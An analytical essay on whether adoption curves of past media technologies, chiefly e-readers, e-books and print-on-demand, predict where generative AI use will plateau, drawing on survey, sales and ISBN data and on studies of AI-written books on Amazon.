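# Do the adoption curves of past media technologies predict where generative AI use will level off?

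## What an adoption curve measures and what counts as a plateau

An adoption curve is a graph of how widely people or firms use a technology over time. Many start slowly, climb steeply and then flatten. Forecasters have long studied the curves of older technologies to guess where a new one will level off. The e-reader, print-on-demand, the MP3 and streaming look like natural precedents for generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that produces text, images, sound or code on request. All four older technologies spread quickly and then, at least by some measures, levelled off, declined or gave way to something newer. Whether that pattern predicts anything about AI depends a good deal on what the curves measure.

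The question matters because forecasts of AI's effects on work must assume how many people will use it and how soon. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a forecast of the jobs that AI agents may displace, assumes an S-shaped adoption curve for each group of regions. The forecasters chose the steepness and midpoint of each curve themselves, then compared their choices with outside data. Moving a midpoint by two years would change the forecast. AI's effects also depend on more than what the software can do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found more modest effects in labour-force surveys and administrative records than in experiments, and attributed the gap largely to slow reorganisation inside firms and uneven uptake. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, warns against equating rapid adoption with an immediate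 change in productivity.

### Reach and intensity

"Adoption" can refer to reach or intensity, which can change independently. Reach is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, by a stated definition and over a stated period. The definition matters because "used a chatbot this week" and "has ever used a chatbot" give very different figures for the same population. Intensity is how much those users use the technology. It can be measured in hours, tasks or money, or for AI in tokens, the small units of text that language models process and that their sellers charge for.

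In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 use a chatbot in the first year, for an average of two hours a month. Two years later, 400 still use it, but for an average of six hours. A curve of reach, the share of adults who use the chatbot, would show a plateau at 40 percent, even though total use had tripled from 800 hours a month to 2,400. Reach can also rise while total use falls. If 500 people use the chatbot a year later but average only four hours, reach rises to 50 percent and total use drops to 2,000 hours.

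In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) make the same split with payment cards. The number of card transactions per person in a country equals the fraction of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. They point out that the usual measure of diffusion, the share of potential adopters who have adopted, ignores the second factor, so a company counts as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. That can hide most of what matters economically. They cite Clark's work on cotton mills around 1910, in which differences in how intensively mills used spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries.

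For AI, use has already grown faster than the number of users, though it is hard to say by how much. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's token volume grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024. ChatGPT's user numbers grew at most about threefold in that time, so tokens per user may have risen as much as twentyfold. However, Altman did not specify which tokens the figure covered, and longer replies from the software raise the count even if people's behavior doesn't change. The investor Benaich (2026) writes in *AI adoption in 2026* that "there is no single AI adoption rate." Survey answers, observed payments and financial returns measure different things.

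### The S-curve and its formula

The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003, fifth edition; first published in 1962) defines diffusion as the process by which members of a social system communicate an innovation to one another over time. A few innovators adopt first. The curve "takes off" at about 10 to 20 percent adoption, when people start hearing about the innovation from others they know. It steepens as more people adopt in each period, then flattens because fewer people remain who have not yet adopted.

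The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - m)))

Here y(t) is the level of adoption at time t, and K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The growth rate r sets how steep the climb is, and m is the midpoint, the date when adoption is half the ceiling. (When t equals m, the exponent is zero, so the denominator is 2 and y is K/2.) The speed of growth at any time is r × y × (1 - y/K), where y represents the people who have already adopted and 1 - y/K is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters, and it slows again near the ceiling because little room is left. It is fastest at the midpoint, when y is half of K.

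In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Griliches fitted this formula to the spread of hybrid seed corn across American states and crop-reporting districts, reducing the differences between places to differences in three numbers. His later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), converts r into years. When r is 1, adoption takes four years to climb from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling, and when r is 0.5, it takes eight. The job-displacement forecast, *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, uses a growth rate of 0.85 for its leading regions, which makes the climb a little under five years. A logistic curve fitted to nine years of McKinsey's company surveys gave 0.25, or about sixteen years. The paper treats 0.25 as a lower bound because the surveys cover every kind of machine learning. The fit was also poor.

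Well before the midpoint, the formula's growth is almost exponential, and quite different ceilings fit the same early points. Estimating K from early data therefore requires evidence beyond the curve itself, which matters for generative AI in particular.

Economists and sociologists also disagree about why adoption follows an S-curve, and their explanations have different implications for the ceiling. In epidemic models, people adopt a technology once they hear about it from someone who has it, so the curve flattens when everyone has heard. In probit models, people differ in what adoption would cost or earn them, and each adopts when it becomes worthwhile. If probit models are right, a plateau means that everyone who finds the technology worthwhile at its current price and quality has adopted it, so a lower price or a better product should raise the plateau.

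The logistic curve fits reach well, but it fits much worse once the measure includes intensity. Comin and Mestieri report that S-shaped curves give a good fit to shares of adopters in studies ranging from seed corn to tetracycline prescriptions. They also describe a test on 115 technologies in many countries, with measures such as cars or electricity output per head. The test excluded series with too little curvature to fit and technologies made obsolete by better ones, which left 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country. The logistic did not fit well in 53 percent of them. The most common problem, in 1,098 cases, was a ceiling that kept growing, as it did for cars, trucks, televisions and personal computers. A ceiling in a reach series therefore does not justify assuming that total use will stop growing at the same time.

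### Four ways a curve can flatten

In Rogers's account, the curve levels off because almost everybody has the technology. This happened with hybrid corn. By 1959, according to Griliches, farmers in most of the Corn Belt were planting hybrid seed on close to 100 percent of their corn acreage.

Limited demand produces the same shape at a lower level. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrid seed had already reached its final level of only about 30 to 60 percent of the acreage by 1959. Farmers there knew about hybrid seed, but yields were so low and variable that it was profitable only on the better land or under irrigation. Griliches notes that a ceiling of this kind "is not unique or constant", since better hybrids, a better market for corn or a large change in acreage would shift it. Still, a constant ceiling fit his data in nearly all areas.

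An adoption curve can also flatten and then fall because a newer technology replaces the old one. Rogers calls the decision to drop an innovation after adopting it discontinuance, and he gives two reasons for it, disappointment and the arrival of something better. Comin and Mestieri list sailing ships, paper cheques and Bessemer steel among the technologies that lost out to a rival. The logistic formula cannot describe this decline, because with a positive growth rate it only rises. We can also learn little about demand for a job from the decline of one technology that did it. Steelmakers, for example, made more steel after they gave up the Bessemer process.

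Marketing researchers use the word "saddle" for a sudden, deep and sustained drop in a new product's sales after its early boom, followed by a gradual recovery to the old peak. *Getting a grip on the saddle* (2011) looked for the pattern in sales of ten products across 19 countries and found it fairly pervasive. On average it began at about 30 percent penetration and lasted eight years, with sales down 29 percent at the lowest point. In *Blazing Saddles* (2006), Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues found a clear saddle of at least a year in six of seven product categories, all but the cell phone. They argue that early enthusiasts and mainstream buyers form two markets that communicate poorly, so sales to the first group can fall before sales to the second pick up. Their model accounted well for the slump in four of those six categories. Other possible explanations are recessions and buyers waiting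 for a better generation of the product.

Saddles are a pattern in sales, which measure something different from reach. If each household buys a device once, annual sales are the slope of the reach curve. If reach follows a logistic curve, sales peak when ownership is at half its ceiling and then fall, while ownership keeps rising for years. Falling shipments are therefore weak evidence that people have stopped using a device. The evidence is even weaker for durable devices, because owners who are happy with an old one do not appear in the sales figures.

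In the first flat year, saturation, limited demand, replacement and a pause look alike on a graph. Other data can help tell some of them apart. Surveys can show how many non-users remain and whether they want the technology, and usage figures may show a successor growing. A pause is the hardest to recognise because only a later recovery identifies it, and that can take eight years. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that the share of firms paying for AI seemed to have stopped rising after ten months of growth, but the payment figures alone could not show which of the four explanations applied.

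### Reference classes and the thing counted

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to predict a new one. Choosing it often affects the forecast more than any other step. Epoch AI's reference class for ChatGPT was electricity, the telephone, the microwave and other things that American households acquired over the twentieth century. Extrapolating the trend in that class to 2022, Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT would take about eight years to reach 10 percent of Americans and thirteen years to reach 70 percent. ChatGPT passed 10 percent, measured by weekly use, in just under two years. Epoch AI concedes that household electronics may not be the most informative comparison.

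The researchers included in that class only technologies that had reached 70 percent of households, and they acknowledge the selection bias. The bias hardly matters for comparing speeds of adoption, but it makes the class useless for predicting ceilings, because nobody could learn from it how often a technology stops at 30 percent. A list of e-readers, print-on-demand, MP3s and streaming has the opposite fault if they were chosen because each levelled off, declined or was replaced. The technologies in a class have to be chosen for some reason other than how their curves ended. Some economists would group AI with electricity and the computer rather than with media technologies, because they see it as a general-purpose technology, one that firms use across most of the economy and that keeps improving and prompting further inventions.

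The four media technologies are also different kinds of things, and that difference matters. It shows why Rogers called it an important problem in diffusion research to determine where one innovation stops and the next begins.

An e-reader is a handheld device for reading books, such as Amazon's Kindle. An e-book is the file it displays, which also opens on a phone or tablet, so people can stop using an e-reader and keep reading e-books. Print-on-demand is a manufacturing method in which the printer makes a copy after a customer orders it, so the publisher does not have to hold stock. Its adopters are publishers and self-publishing authors, and readers may not know that their copy was made this way. The MP3 is a file format that compresses recorded sound into small files, which made it practical to download songs and carry thousands of them on a pocket player. Streaming delivers music or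 video from a company's servers as it plays, usually for a monthly fee or with advertisements, and leaves the user no copy to keep.

A curve that tracks a format shows the MP3 rising and falling, while one that tracks a function, listening to recorded music over the internet, shows a single long rise as listeners moved from MP3s to streaming. Both curves are accurate, but they support opposite predictions. A curve for a single product is narrower still, since one music service can fail while streaming as a whole grows.

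Generative AI has the same layers. ChatGPT is a product, while getting software to write, answer or draw on request is a function that several companies' products perform. The starting date also depends on the layer. Epoch AI notes that counting from GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, adds about two years to the adoption time, while counting from language models in general would stretch it over decades. Individual models are routinely replaced. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest version within two months of its release. A separate curve for each of those models would show a short, steep rise and fall, although total use of AI was climbing over the same period.

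## Sales and survey records: e-readers and e-books

Amazon released the Kindle e-reader in 2007, Barnes & Noble released the Nook in 2009, and Apple released the iPad, a tablet that can also display books, in 2010. Three sets of American figures cover what came next, and each could be taken for "the e-book adoption curve". The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked adults whether they owned an e-reader and, separately, whether they had read an e-book in the past twelve months. The Association of American Publishers (AAP), a trade body, added up what publishers earned from each format.

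| Year | Adults who own an e-reader | Adults who read an e-book in the past year | E-books' share of trade publishers' revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | – | – | 1.2% |
| 2011 | 10% | 17% | 17.0% |
| 2012 | 19% | 23% | 22.5% |
| 2014 | 32% | 28% | – |
| 2015 | 19% | 27% | just under 20% |
| 2016 | – | 28% | 17.6% (nine months) |
| 2019 | – | 25% | – |
| 2021 | – | 30% | – |
| 2025 | – | 31% | about 10% |

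E-reader ownership, e-book reading and e-books' share of revenue all rose until 2012. After that, ownership peaked and dropped, reading held steady and later rose slightly, and the revenue share fell by more than half.

### The device

E-reader ownership rose from 4 percent of adults in May 2010 to 24 percent in September 2013 and 32 percent in January 2014, according to Pew Research Center's *E-Reading Rises as Device Ownership Jumps* (2014). By spring 2015 it had fallen to 19 percent, according to Anderson's *Technology Device Ownership* (2015).

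The peak depends on a single Pew poll of 1,005 adults, taken in the first days of January 2014, just after Christmas. Its margin of error was about 3.5 points. The 2015 figure comes from a half-sample of 959 adults with a similar margin. The 13-point drop is too big to be chance, since the margin on the difference between two such polls is about five points. But if the January poll counted many new gifts that people soon stopped using, the lasting decline was much smaller, from about a quarter of adults to about a fifth.

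Later figures do not settle the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) covers only cellphones and smartphones. YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), a poll of American adult citizens, did not separate e-readers from tablets. Forty percent of respondents said they use "a tablet or e-reader" now, and 32 percent said they used to.

### The readers

Bishop (2026) reports in *Americans still opt for print books over digital or audio versions* that the share of adults who had read an e-book in the past year rose from 17 percent in 2011 to 28 percent in 2014, stayed between 25 and 28 percent through 2019, and reached 31 percent in October 2025. Pew polled by phone up to 2021 and by web and phone in 2025, so the last figure is not strictly comparable with the others. This difference matters less because the share had already risen from 25 to 30 percent between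 two phone polls.

Most of the growth since 2014 came from people aged 65 and over, among whom the share who read e-books rose from 12 to 23 percent. The share rose four points among people under 30 and hardly changed among those aged 30 to 64. Some of the older readers were presumably already reading e-books in 2014, when they were in their fifties.

### The money

Trade books are books sold to general readers, as opposed to textbooks and professional works. E-books' share of trade publishers' revenue rose from 1.18 percent in 2008 to 3.17 percent in 2009, 16.98 percent in 2011 and 22.55 percent in 2012, according to AAP figures in Book Business' *Trade Publishers' Net Revenue Grows 6.2% for Calendar Year 2012*. The AAP warned that the participating publishers and the definitions had changed too much to compare years directly. The nineteenfold rise is too large to dismiss because of those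 changes, but the decimals are not reliable. BookStats, a separate estimate of the whole industry, put e-books at 20 percent of trade sales in 2012, or $3.04 billion, as Publishers Weekly's *Trade Books a Winner in 2012* (2013) reported.

Growth then slowed abruptly. Revenue from adult e-books rose 33 percent in 2012, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trade Up, Industry Down in 2012, StatShot Shows*, but only 3.8 percent in 2013, according to The Bookseller. By 2015 e-books made up a little under 20 percent of trade revenue, according to The Week's *A brief look at how we read books today*. In the first nine months of 2016 their sales dropped 18.7 percent and their share was 17.6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No, ebooks aren't dying*.

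The Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report* puts print at 76.3 percent of trade revenue in 2025 and digital formats at 21.5 percent. The digital figure now includes downloaded audiobooks, which bring in more than e-books ($2.5 billion against $2.2 billion across the industry), so it isn't directly comparable to the similar e-book share of 2012. The Association of American Publishers' *AAP December 2025 StatShot Report*, which covers only the publishers that report monthly, puts e-books at $1 billion out of $9.8 billion, about a tenth. The equivalent reports for 2012 put them at $1.54 billion. According to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report* for 2024, e-book revenue grew 2.0 percent in total between 2020 and 2024, while digital audio revenue grew 78.1 percent.

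### Phones and tablets took over the e-reader's job

E-reader ownership fell while e-book reading continued because people could read e-books on devices they already carried. Anderson's figures for Americans aged 18 to 29 show this most clearly. Dashes mark years in which Pew did not ask the question.

| Owned by adults aged 18–29 (%) | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
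| Smartphone | – | 52 | 65 | 79 | 85 | 86 |
| Tablet | 5 | 13 | 32 | 36 | 48 | 50 |
| E-reader | 5 | 8 | 27 | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| MP3 player | 75 | 71 | – | 62 | – | 51 |
| Game console | 62 | – | – | 71 | – | 56 |

Smartphones and tablets rise throughout, while e-readers and MP3 players end well below their peaks. Anderson attributes this to smartphones becoming all-purpose devices that could replace music players, e-readers and gaming devices. The explanation is shaky for gaming, since console ownership among all adults had stayed at 40 percent for five years and ownership of portable gaming devices was about the same as in 2009. A phone works well as a music player and passably as a book, but it is a poor substitute for a console. The figures for young adults are also noisy, with a margin of error of six points on the full sample and more on questions that Pew asked only half of it. Their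 drop in e-reader ownership from 28 to 18 percent would be weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the national figures.

Surveys of what people read on give better evidence. According to Pew Research Center's *Book Reading 2016* (2016), the share of adults who read books on a tablet rose from 4 to 15 percent between 2011 and 2016, and the share who read them on a phone rose from 5 to 13 percent. The share who read them on dedicated e-readers rose from 7 to 8 percent.

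Pew describes e-reader use as stable, but it compares only 2011 and 2016. In its January 2014 poll, 190 of the 1,005 respondents owned an e-reader and had read an e-book in the past year, and 87 percent of those 190 had read on the device. That is roughly one adult in six, a crude figure because it ignores the survey's weighting. If it is about right, the share of adults reading on e-readers roughly doubled between 2011 and 2014 and had halved again by 2016. Meanwhile, the share reading e-books on any device rose from 17 to 28 percent between 2011 and 2014 and was still 28 percent in 2016.

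E-readers kept some committed users. In the 2014 poll, 53 percent of e-reader owners who read e-books did so on the device at least weekly, compared with 12 percent of cellphone owners who read e-books. Pew couldn't tell whether e-readers made people read more or keen readers were more likely to buy them. Meanwhile, smartphone ownership rose from 35 percent of adults in 2011 to 91 percent in 2026.

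### Why the format stopped where it did

The explanation people in the book trade give most often is price. In 2015 HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster renegotiated their contracts with Amazon and won the right to set their own e-book prices, which ended the discounts Amazon had often given. The major publishers raised prices that year, taking the average e-book from $6 to nearly $10, according to the Los Angeles Times. Peter Hildick-Smith of Codex, a publishing research firm, said buyers expected to pay well under $9 for a Kindle book and started to hesitate above $10. Brian O'Leary of the Book Industry Study Group said publishers wanted to protect the value of print.

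Publishers Weekly made a broader version of the charge in 2016, arguing that the major publishers had "put a collective thumb on the scales" as soon as the market began to boom, through a scheme with Apple to raise e-book prices and restrictions on library lending, such as expiry dates and limits on the number of loans. In a Pew survey that year, only 44 percent of Americans knew that their public library lent e-books, although nearly all public libraries did.

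The 2015 price rises don't fit the timing of the slowdown very well. Growth in 2012 was already the slowest since 2008, and it almost stopped in 2013, two years before the new contracts. Higher prices probably explain part of the drop in 2015 and 2016. Revenue fell even though each copy cost more, so the major publishers' e-book sales must have fallen by a larger percentage in copies than in revenue. But the share of adults who read an e-book barely changed in Pew's surveys, from 27 percent in 2015 to 28 percent in 2016 and 26 percent in 2018. The earlier scheme with Apple is harder to rule out as a cause, because it began while sales were still climbing and nobody can observe how they would have grown without it.

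A second explanation is that many readers like paper. In early 2014, 52 percent of American book readers read only print and 4 percent read only e-books. Of the people who read e-books, 87 percent also read printed books, so most people who took up the format added it to print. This varies little with age. In 2016, about 6 percent of adults under 30 read only in digital formats, against 5 percent of those 50 and older, and in 2025, 66 percent of adults under 30 and 65 percent of those over 65 read print. So there is no sign of a generation that has given up paper and will raise average e-book use as it ages. An online YouGov poll of 29,000 Americans, which Publishers Lunch reported, found that 45 percent of respondents, and a third of those aged 18 to 44, owned no e-books.

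However, none of these surveys separates readers' preference for a format from the effect of price. Someone who picks a $12 paperback over a $10 e-book might have chosen the e-book if it cost $6.

Genre is the explanation with the clearest data. In 2012, according to the AAP, e-books made up 26 percent of revenue from adult trade books, 14 percent from children's books and 10 percent from religious books. History of Information's *E-Books Account for About 20% of Trade Book Sales* reports that BookStats named adult fiction as the format's main driver. Within fiction, genres such as romance, crime and fantasy moved furthest to e-books. According to TeleRead, Author Earnings, which estimated book sales from Amazon's bestseller rankings, found that 86 percent of Amazon's top 2,500 genre-fiction bestsellers were e-books. That figure counts places on a list, so it is weaker evidence about copies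 sold. The pattern resembles Griliches's finding that the ceiling on hybrid corn adoption depended on how profitable the seed was in each place. A novel that someone reads once, quickly, loses little on a screen, but a picture book or a gift Bible loses a lot.

Yet genre explains the ordering better than it explains the later decline. At religious presses the e-book share fell from about 10 percent in 2012 to about 5 percent in 2025, nearly the same proportional drop as in trade publishing as a whole. Whatever caused the decline therefore affected very different kinds of books at once. Possible causes include the growth of audiobooks and the rise in e-book prices.

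### The books that the trade figures miss

A serious objection to all of the revenue figures is that they leave out much of what people read on a Kindle. Many authors publish their own e-books through Amazon without an ISBN, the standard number the book industry uses to track titles. In January 2016, 43 percent of the e-books that Americans bought on Amazon each day had no ISBN, and the AAP's monthly reports captured only 29 percent of the purchases, according to Author Earnings, as TeleRead reported. Author Earnings put the uncounted spending at more than $1 billion a year and concluded that e-book sales were still growing in dollars. According to TeleRead's account of a later edition, self-published titles rose from 27 to 44 percent of Amazon's e-book units between February 2014 and May 2016, though they took only about a quarter of the dollars.

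More recent versions of the argument cite subscriptions and library loans. The New Publishing Standard, a trade commentary site, calls the e-book plateau "a measurement error, not a market truth". It points to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which paid authors and small presses just under $700 million in 2025, and to 379 million e-book loans that year through OverDrive, the main supplier of digital books to libraries. OverDrive's *Libraries Break Digital Lending Records in 2025* (2026) reports a record 820 million loans worldwide across all formats.

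Author Earnings estimated how many copies each book sold from its sales rank. For the 2016 report, it rebuilt the conversion using Amazon's own daily sales data for hundreds of titles, and it claimed to match the company's total to within 2 percent. Book Business called its methods problematic and said its agenda plainly favoured self-publishing. However, the AAP itself now uses research on self-publishing as one of the reference points for its annual estimate.

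Print earned about $16.6 billion of the $21.7 billion in trade revenue in 2025, or 76 percent, and e-books earned about 10 percent. Adding the whole Kindle Unlimited payout and another $1 billion for self-published e-books sold singly, to account for the revenue that critics say is missing, would lower print's share to about 71 percent and raise that of e-books to about 17 percent. These additions are generous, because the payout is not limited to American readers and the AAP's estimate may already include some self-published sales. For print to fall below half, the uncounted digital revenue would have to exceed $11 billion, around five times all the e-book revenue that the AAP counts.

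Correcting for the omission could turn a steep decline in e-books into a mild one, or possibly into none, but it could not produce a digital majority. The omission also cannot explain the plateau in readers, because Pew asks people whether they read an e-book, regardless of who published it. The share who said yes stayed between 25 and 28 percent from 2014 to 2019, while self-publishing was booming on Amazon.

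Pew's question would not show whether the same readers were reading many more e-books each. There is only indirect evidence on that. The share of adults who read more than 20 books a year, in any format, was 15 percent in the January 2014 poll and 14 percent in 2025, so if heavy Kindle readers became more common, they seem to have been heavy book readers already.

### The forecast that print would collapse

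Around 2010 to 2012, many people in the industry expected e-books to replace printed books. Len Vlahos, a former executive director of the Book Industry Study Group, remembered e-books as a "rocket ship going straight up" and said that nearly everyone he talked to "thought we were going the way of digital music". Oren Teicher, who ran the American Booksellers Association, recalled in 2017 a "widespread panic" five or six years earlier. Lee Rainie of Pew also described people who had thought printed books would not last much longer. These recollections don't include specific dates or percentages for the predicted decline, so it is hard to say how far the forecasters overestimated e-books, though they clearly did.

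They had some reason for it. The e-book share had multiplied by five between 2009 and 2011, and at that rate it would have passed 80 percent by 2013. The comparison with music was weaker. Listeners lost little that they valued when files replaced discs, because a recording has always needed a machine to play it, but a printed book, as O'Leary pointed out, needs no device.

Print kept most of its readers and its revenue. The share of adults who read a printed book fell from 72 percent in 2011 to 64 percent in 2025, but six of those eight points were lost by 2012. If e-books had been pushing print out, the loss should have continued as e-book reading spread. Hardcovers outsold e-books in 2016 for the first time in five years. American publishers sold 707 million printed books in 2025 up to mid-December, about as many as the year before, and hundreds of new bookshops opened, according to Books+Publishing's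 *Adult fiction stands out in 2025 US book trade roundup* (2026). Trade revenue rose 3.8 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP June 2026 StatShot Report* (2026).

The forecast nearly came true for one kind of printed book, the mass-market paperback. Publishers sold much of their romance and crime fiction in these small, cheap editions. Their adult sales fell 12.4 percent in 2012 as e-book revenue rose by a third. In 2025 mass-market sales fell another 29.2 percent to $84.9 million, less than 1 percent of trade revenue.

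## Production records: print-on-demand and the number of titles

The e-reader and e-book figures count people who bought or read something, while the best-known record for print-on-demand counts new titles, which depend on what publishers and authors decide to put on sale. That count grew more than a hundredfold between 2006 and 2010 and then collapsed, but neither change is much evidence of how many people were reading the books.

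### What the method changed

A conventional press prints from metal plates, and the printer has to make a new set for each title, whatever the size of the run. Suppose, with invented figures, that this setup costs $2,000 and each copy then costs $2. A run of 5,000 costs $2.40 a copy, and a run of 50 costs $42 a copy. The publisher also has to guess demand in advance, store the copies and write off any that don't sell. A print-on-demand machine prints from a digital file, so it needs no plates and can make a single copy to order. If that copy costs $5, print-on-demand is cheaper for titles that sell fewer than about 670 copies and more expensive for bestsellers.

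In 2009 Lightning Source, which belongs to the book wholesaler Ingram, was the largest print-on-demand printer. Publishers Weekly's *On demand printing drove title output in 08* (2009) reported that the publisher John Wiley had 10,000 titles in Lightning's system and that Lightning printed 65,000 copies for Wiley that January. That is an average of 6.5 copies per title worldwide, too few for a publisher to set up a conventional press.

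Amazon entered the print-on-demand business in 2005 by buying BookSurge, which became CreateSpace and later part of Kindle Direct Publishing. Authors upload their own books to Kindle Direct Publishing, and Amazon sells them in print or as e-books.

### Bowker's counts

Bowker, the company that assigns ISBNs in the United States, has published two kinds of count. The older one covers printed books and separates conventional publishers' titles from "non-traditional" ones, which came mostly from reprint houses and self-publishing companies that printed on demand. The newer one covers ISBNs for self-published print books and e-books combined.

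| Year | Traditional (thousands) | Non-traditional, print only (thousands) | Self-published, print and e-book (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 276 | 20 | – |
| 2006 | 274 | 22 | – |
| 2007 | 284 | 123 | – |
| 2008 | 275 | 285 | – |
| 2009 | 302 | 1,033 | – |
| 2010 | 316 | 2,776 | 153 |
| 2011 | 347 | 1,185 | – |
| 2012 | 310 | 2,043 | – |
| 2013 | 305 | 1,108 | 459 |
| 2015 | – | – | 727 |
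| 2017 | – | – | 1,009 |
| 2022 | 584 | – | 2,459 |
| 2023 | 563 | – | 2,638 |
| 2024 | 602 | – | 2,546 |
| 2025 | 642 | – | 3,530 |

The traditional column is not continuous. In 2011 Bowker moved self-published printed books into it, and the figures from 2022 on include e-books.

Non-traditional titles first outnumbered traditional ones in 2008, and by 2010 they did so by nearly nine to one. According to Bowker (2011), BiblioBazaar, General Books and Kessinger produced 2.67 million titles in 2010, or 96 percent of the non-traditional total. All three companies reprinted books that were out of copyright. Amazon's CreateSpace service produced 34,243 titles.

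In Publishers Weekly's *BiblioBazaar How a Company Produces 272,930 Books A Year*, Mitchell Davis, president of BiblioBazaar's parent company, said that producing a book meant making a cover file, a file of the pages and the catalogue data to sell it. He described the business as "really a software company that has books coming out at the end". A title could enter Bowker's count before anyone had ordered a copy.

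Total output fell 63 percent in 2011 as the reprint houses cut back, according to Publishers Weekly (2012). That percentage implies that Bowker had by then raised its 2010 total to about 4.1 million. After a partial recovery, non-traditional output fell 46 percent in 2013. Bowker's Han Huang called the 2013 drop "a market correction" after unusually heavy investment in reprints, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print output dipped in 2013*.

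The collapse mostly reflected a change of plan at a few companies, though on a graph it looks like a technology that boomed and failed. Self-published ISBNs, many of them for paperbacks that Amazon or Ingram print on demand, rose nearly fivefold between 2010 and 2015.

Self-published output has kept growing, though not steadily. It fell 3.5 percent in 2024 and rose 38.7 percent in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026), so the 2024 decline was not the start of a plateau. The 2025 total included 354,684 self-published titles in "games and activities", more than half the number of books that all traditional publishers released.

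### What an ISBN count misses

An ISBN identifies an edition, so a book that comes out in hardcover, paperback and audio counts three times, as BookBrowse (2018) pointed out. ISBN counts also miss the many Amazon e-books that have no ISBN. Self-published e-book ISBNs fell from 155,942 in 2013 to 129,601 in 2017 while self-published e-books were becoming more popular on Amazon, presumably because many authors had stopped getting ISBNs.

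The 2025 total does not separate print books from e-books, so it is hard to say how many of the titles are on-demand books. Print accounted for 87 percent of self-published ISBNs in 2017, but Publishers Weekly says that the vast majority of self-published titles now come out as e-books.

Bowker also revises its figures heavily. Its April 2010 release put non-traditional output for 2009 at 764,448 titles, and a year later Bowker raised the figure to 1,033,065.

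### Titles and readers

Sales records do not show what share of copies or revenue comes from on-demand books. The Association of American Publishers sorts revenue by format and counts paperbacks printed to order with all other paperbacks. Indirect evidence suggests that the extra titles added little to total sales. Sales of printed books were flat in 2025, while the number of new self-published editions rose by almost a million. The sales count may miss some self-published copies, but an increase in reading close to the scale of the increase in titles would be hard to overlook.

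Sales are also very unevenly spread. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) sampled about 330,000 e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025 and used the number of reader ratings as a stand-in for sales. The top tenth of titles in each category and month averaged 1,013 ratings, the next tenth 75 and the third 24. The average over all titles was 113, so the top tenth received about 90 percent of the ratings and the bottom seven tenths together about 1.5 percent. Sales are probably less uneven than this, because the paper finds that they rise less than proportionally with ratings. The sample covers e-books from publishers of every size, so it is only a rough guide to on-demand paperbacks.

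Readers decide whether to buy an e-reader, whereas producers decide whether to print on demand. A household that has an e-reader rarely needs a second, so the number of willing households limits the e-reader's curve. A company with a million print-on-demand titles can add another million, and it will do so as long as it expects each one to earn more than it costs. Once that cost is close to zero, a title that will sell three copies can be worth adding. Readers' time limits how much they read but puts no comparable limit on the catalogue. The number of new titles can therefore grow for years while print-on-demand's share of reading hardly changes, and it can fall sharply without readers noticing.

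### AI-written books

Print-on-demand made books cheaper to publish. Generative AI also reduces the work of writing them, and the number of new books has climbed again. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, about 100,000 new English-language e-books appeared on Amazon each month in 2020 and 2021, and over 300,000 each month in late 2025. Monthly releases of travel books grew ninefold. The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. It flagged almost none of the books released before 2023, 30 percent of those from 2023, 45 percent of those from 2024 and more than 60 percent at the peak in 2025. Since 2023, Amazon has limited how many books an author can upload per day.

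Few people read most of these books. One author's 456 titles in the eight subcategories that the economists tracked in full had 37 ratings in total. In the preview sample, the flagged books averaged 5.9 ratings and the rest 81.9, but many of the others have had years longer to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and comparing books from the same category and month, the economists put the gap at about 61 percent. A little over a third of that gap remains when they compare books by the same author, so most of it reflects differences between writers who use AI and those who don't. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

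The benefit to readers seems small for so many extra books. The January 2026 version of the paper estimated that language models could eventually raise the value readers get from new books, beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. The May revision estimated that AI books raised that value by about 7 percent in 2025. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the later one is the better guide because it is based on direct detection of AI text.

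The strongest evidence that AI-written books reach readers comes from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels through the same detector and matched each novel to its daily Amazon sales. Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged made up 20 percent of the titles and 12.1 percent of sales in the first three months or so after release. But their share of the sample's total sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The sample leaves out titles that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million sellers, so it excludes most of the books that nobody buys.

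Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the catalogue of these novels grew 38-fold in three years while quarterly revenue grew ninefold. These multiples are less dramatic than they sound because the sample starts from nothing in January 2023. Even a constant flow of new novels would have made the catalogue thirteen times as large after thirteen quarters as after the first, and the revenue figure leaves out every novel published before then.

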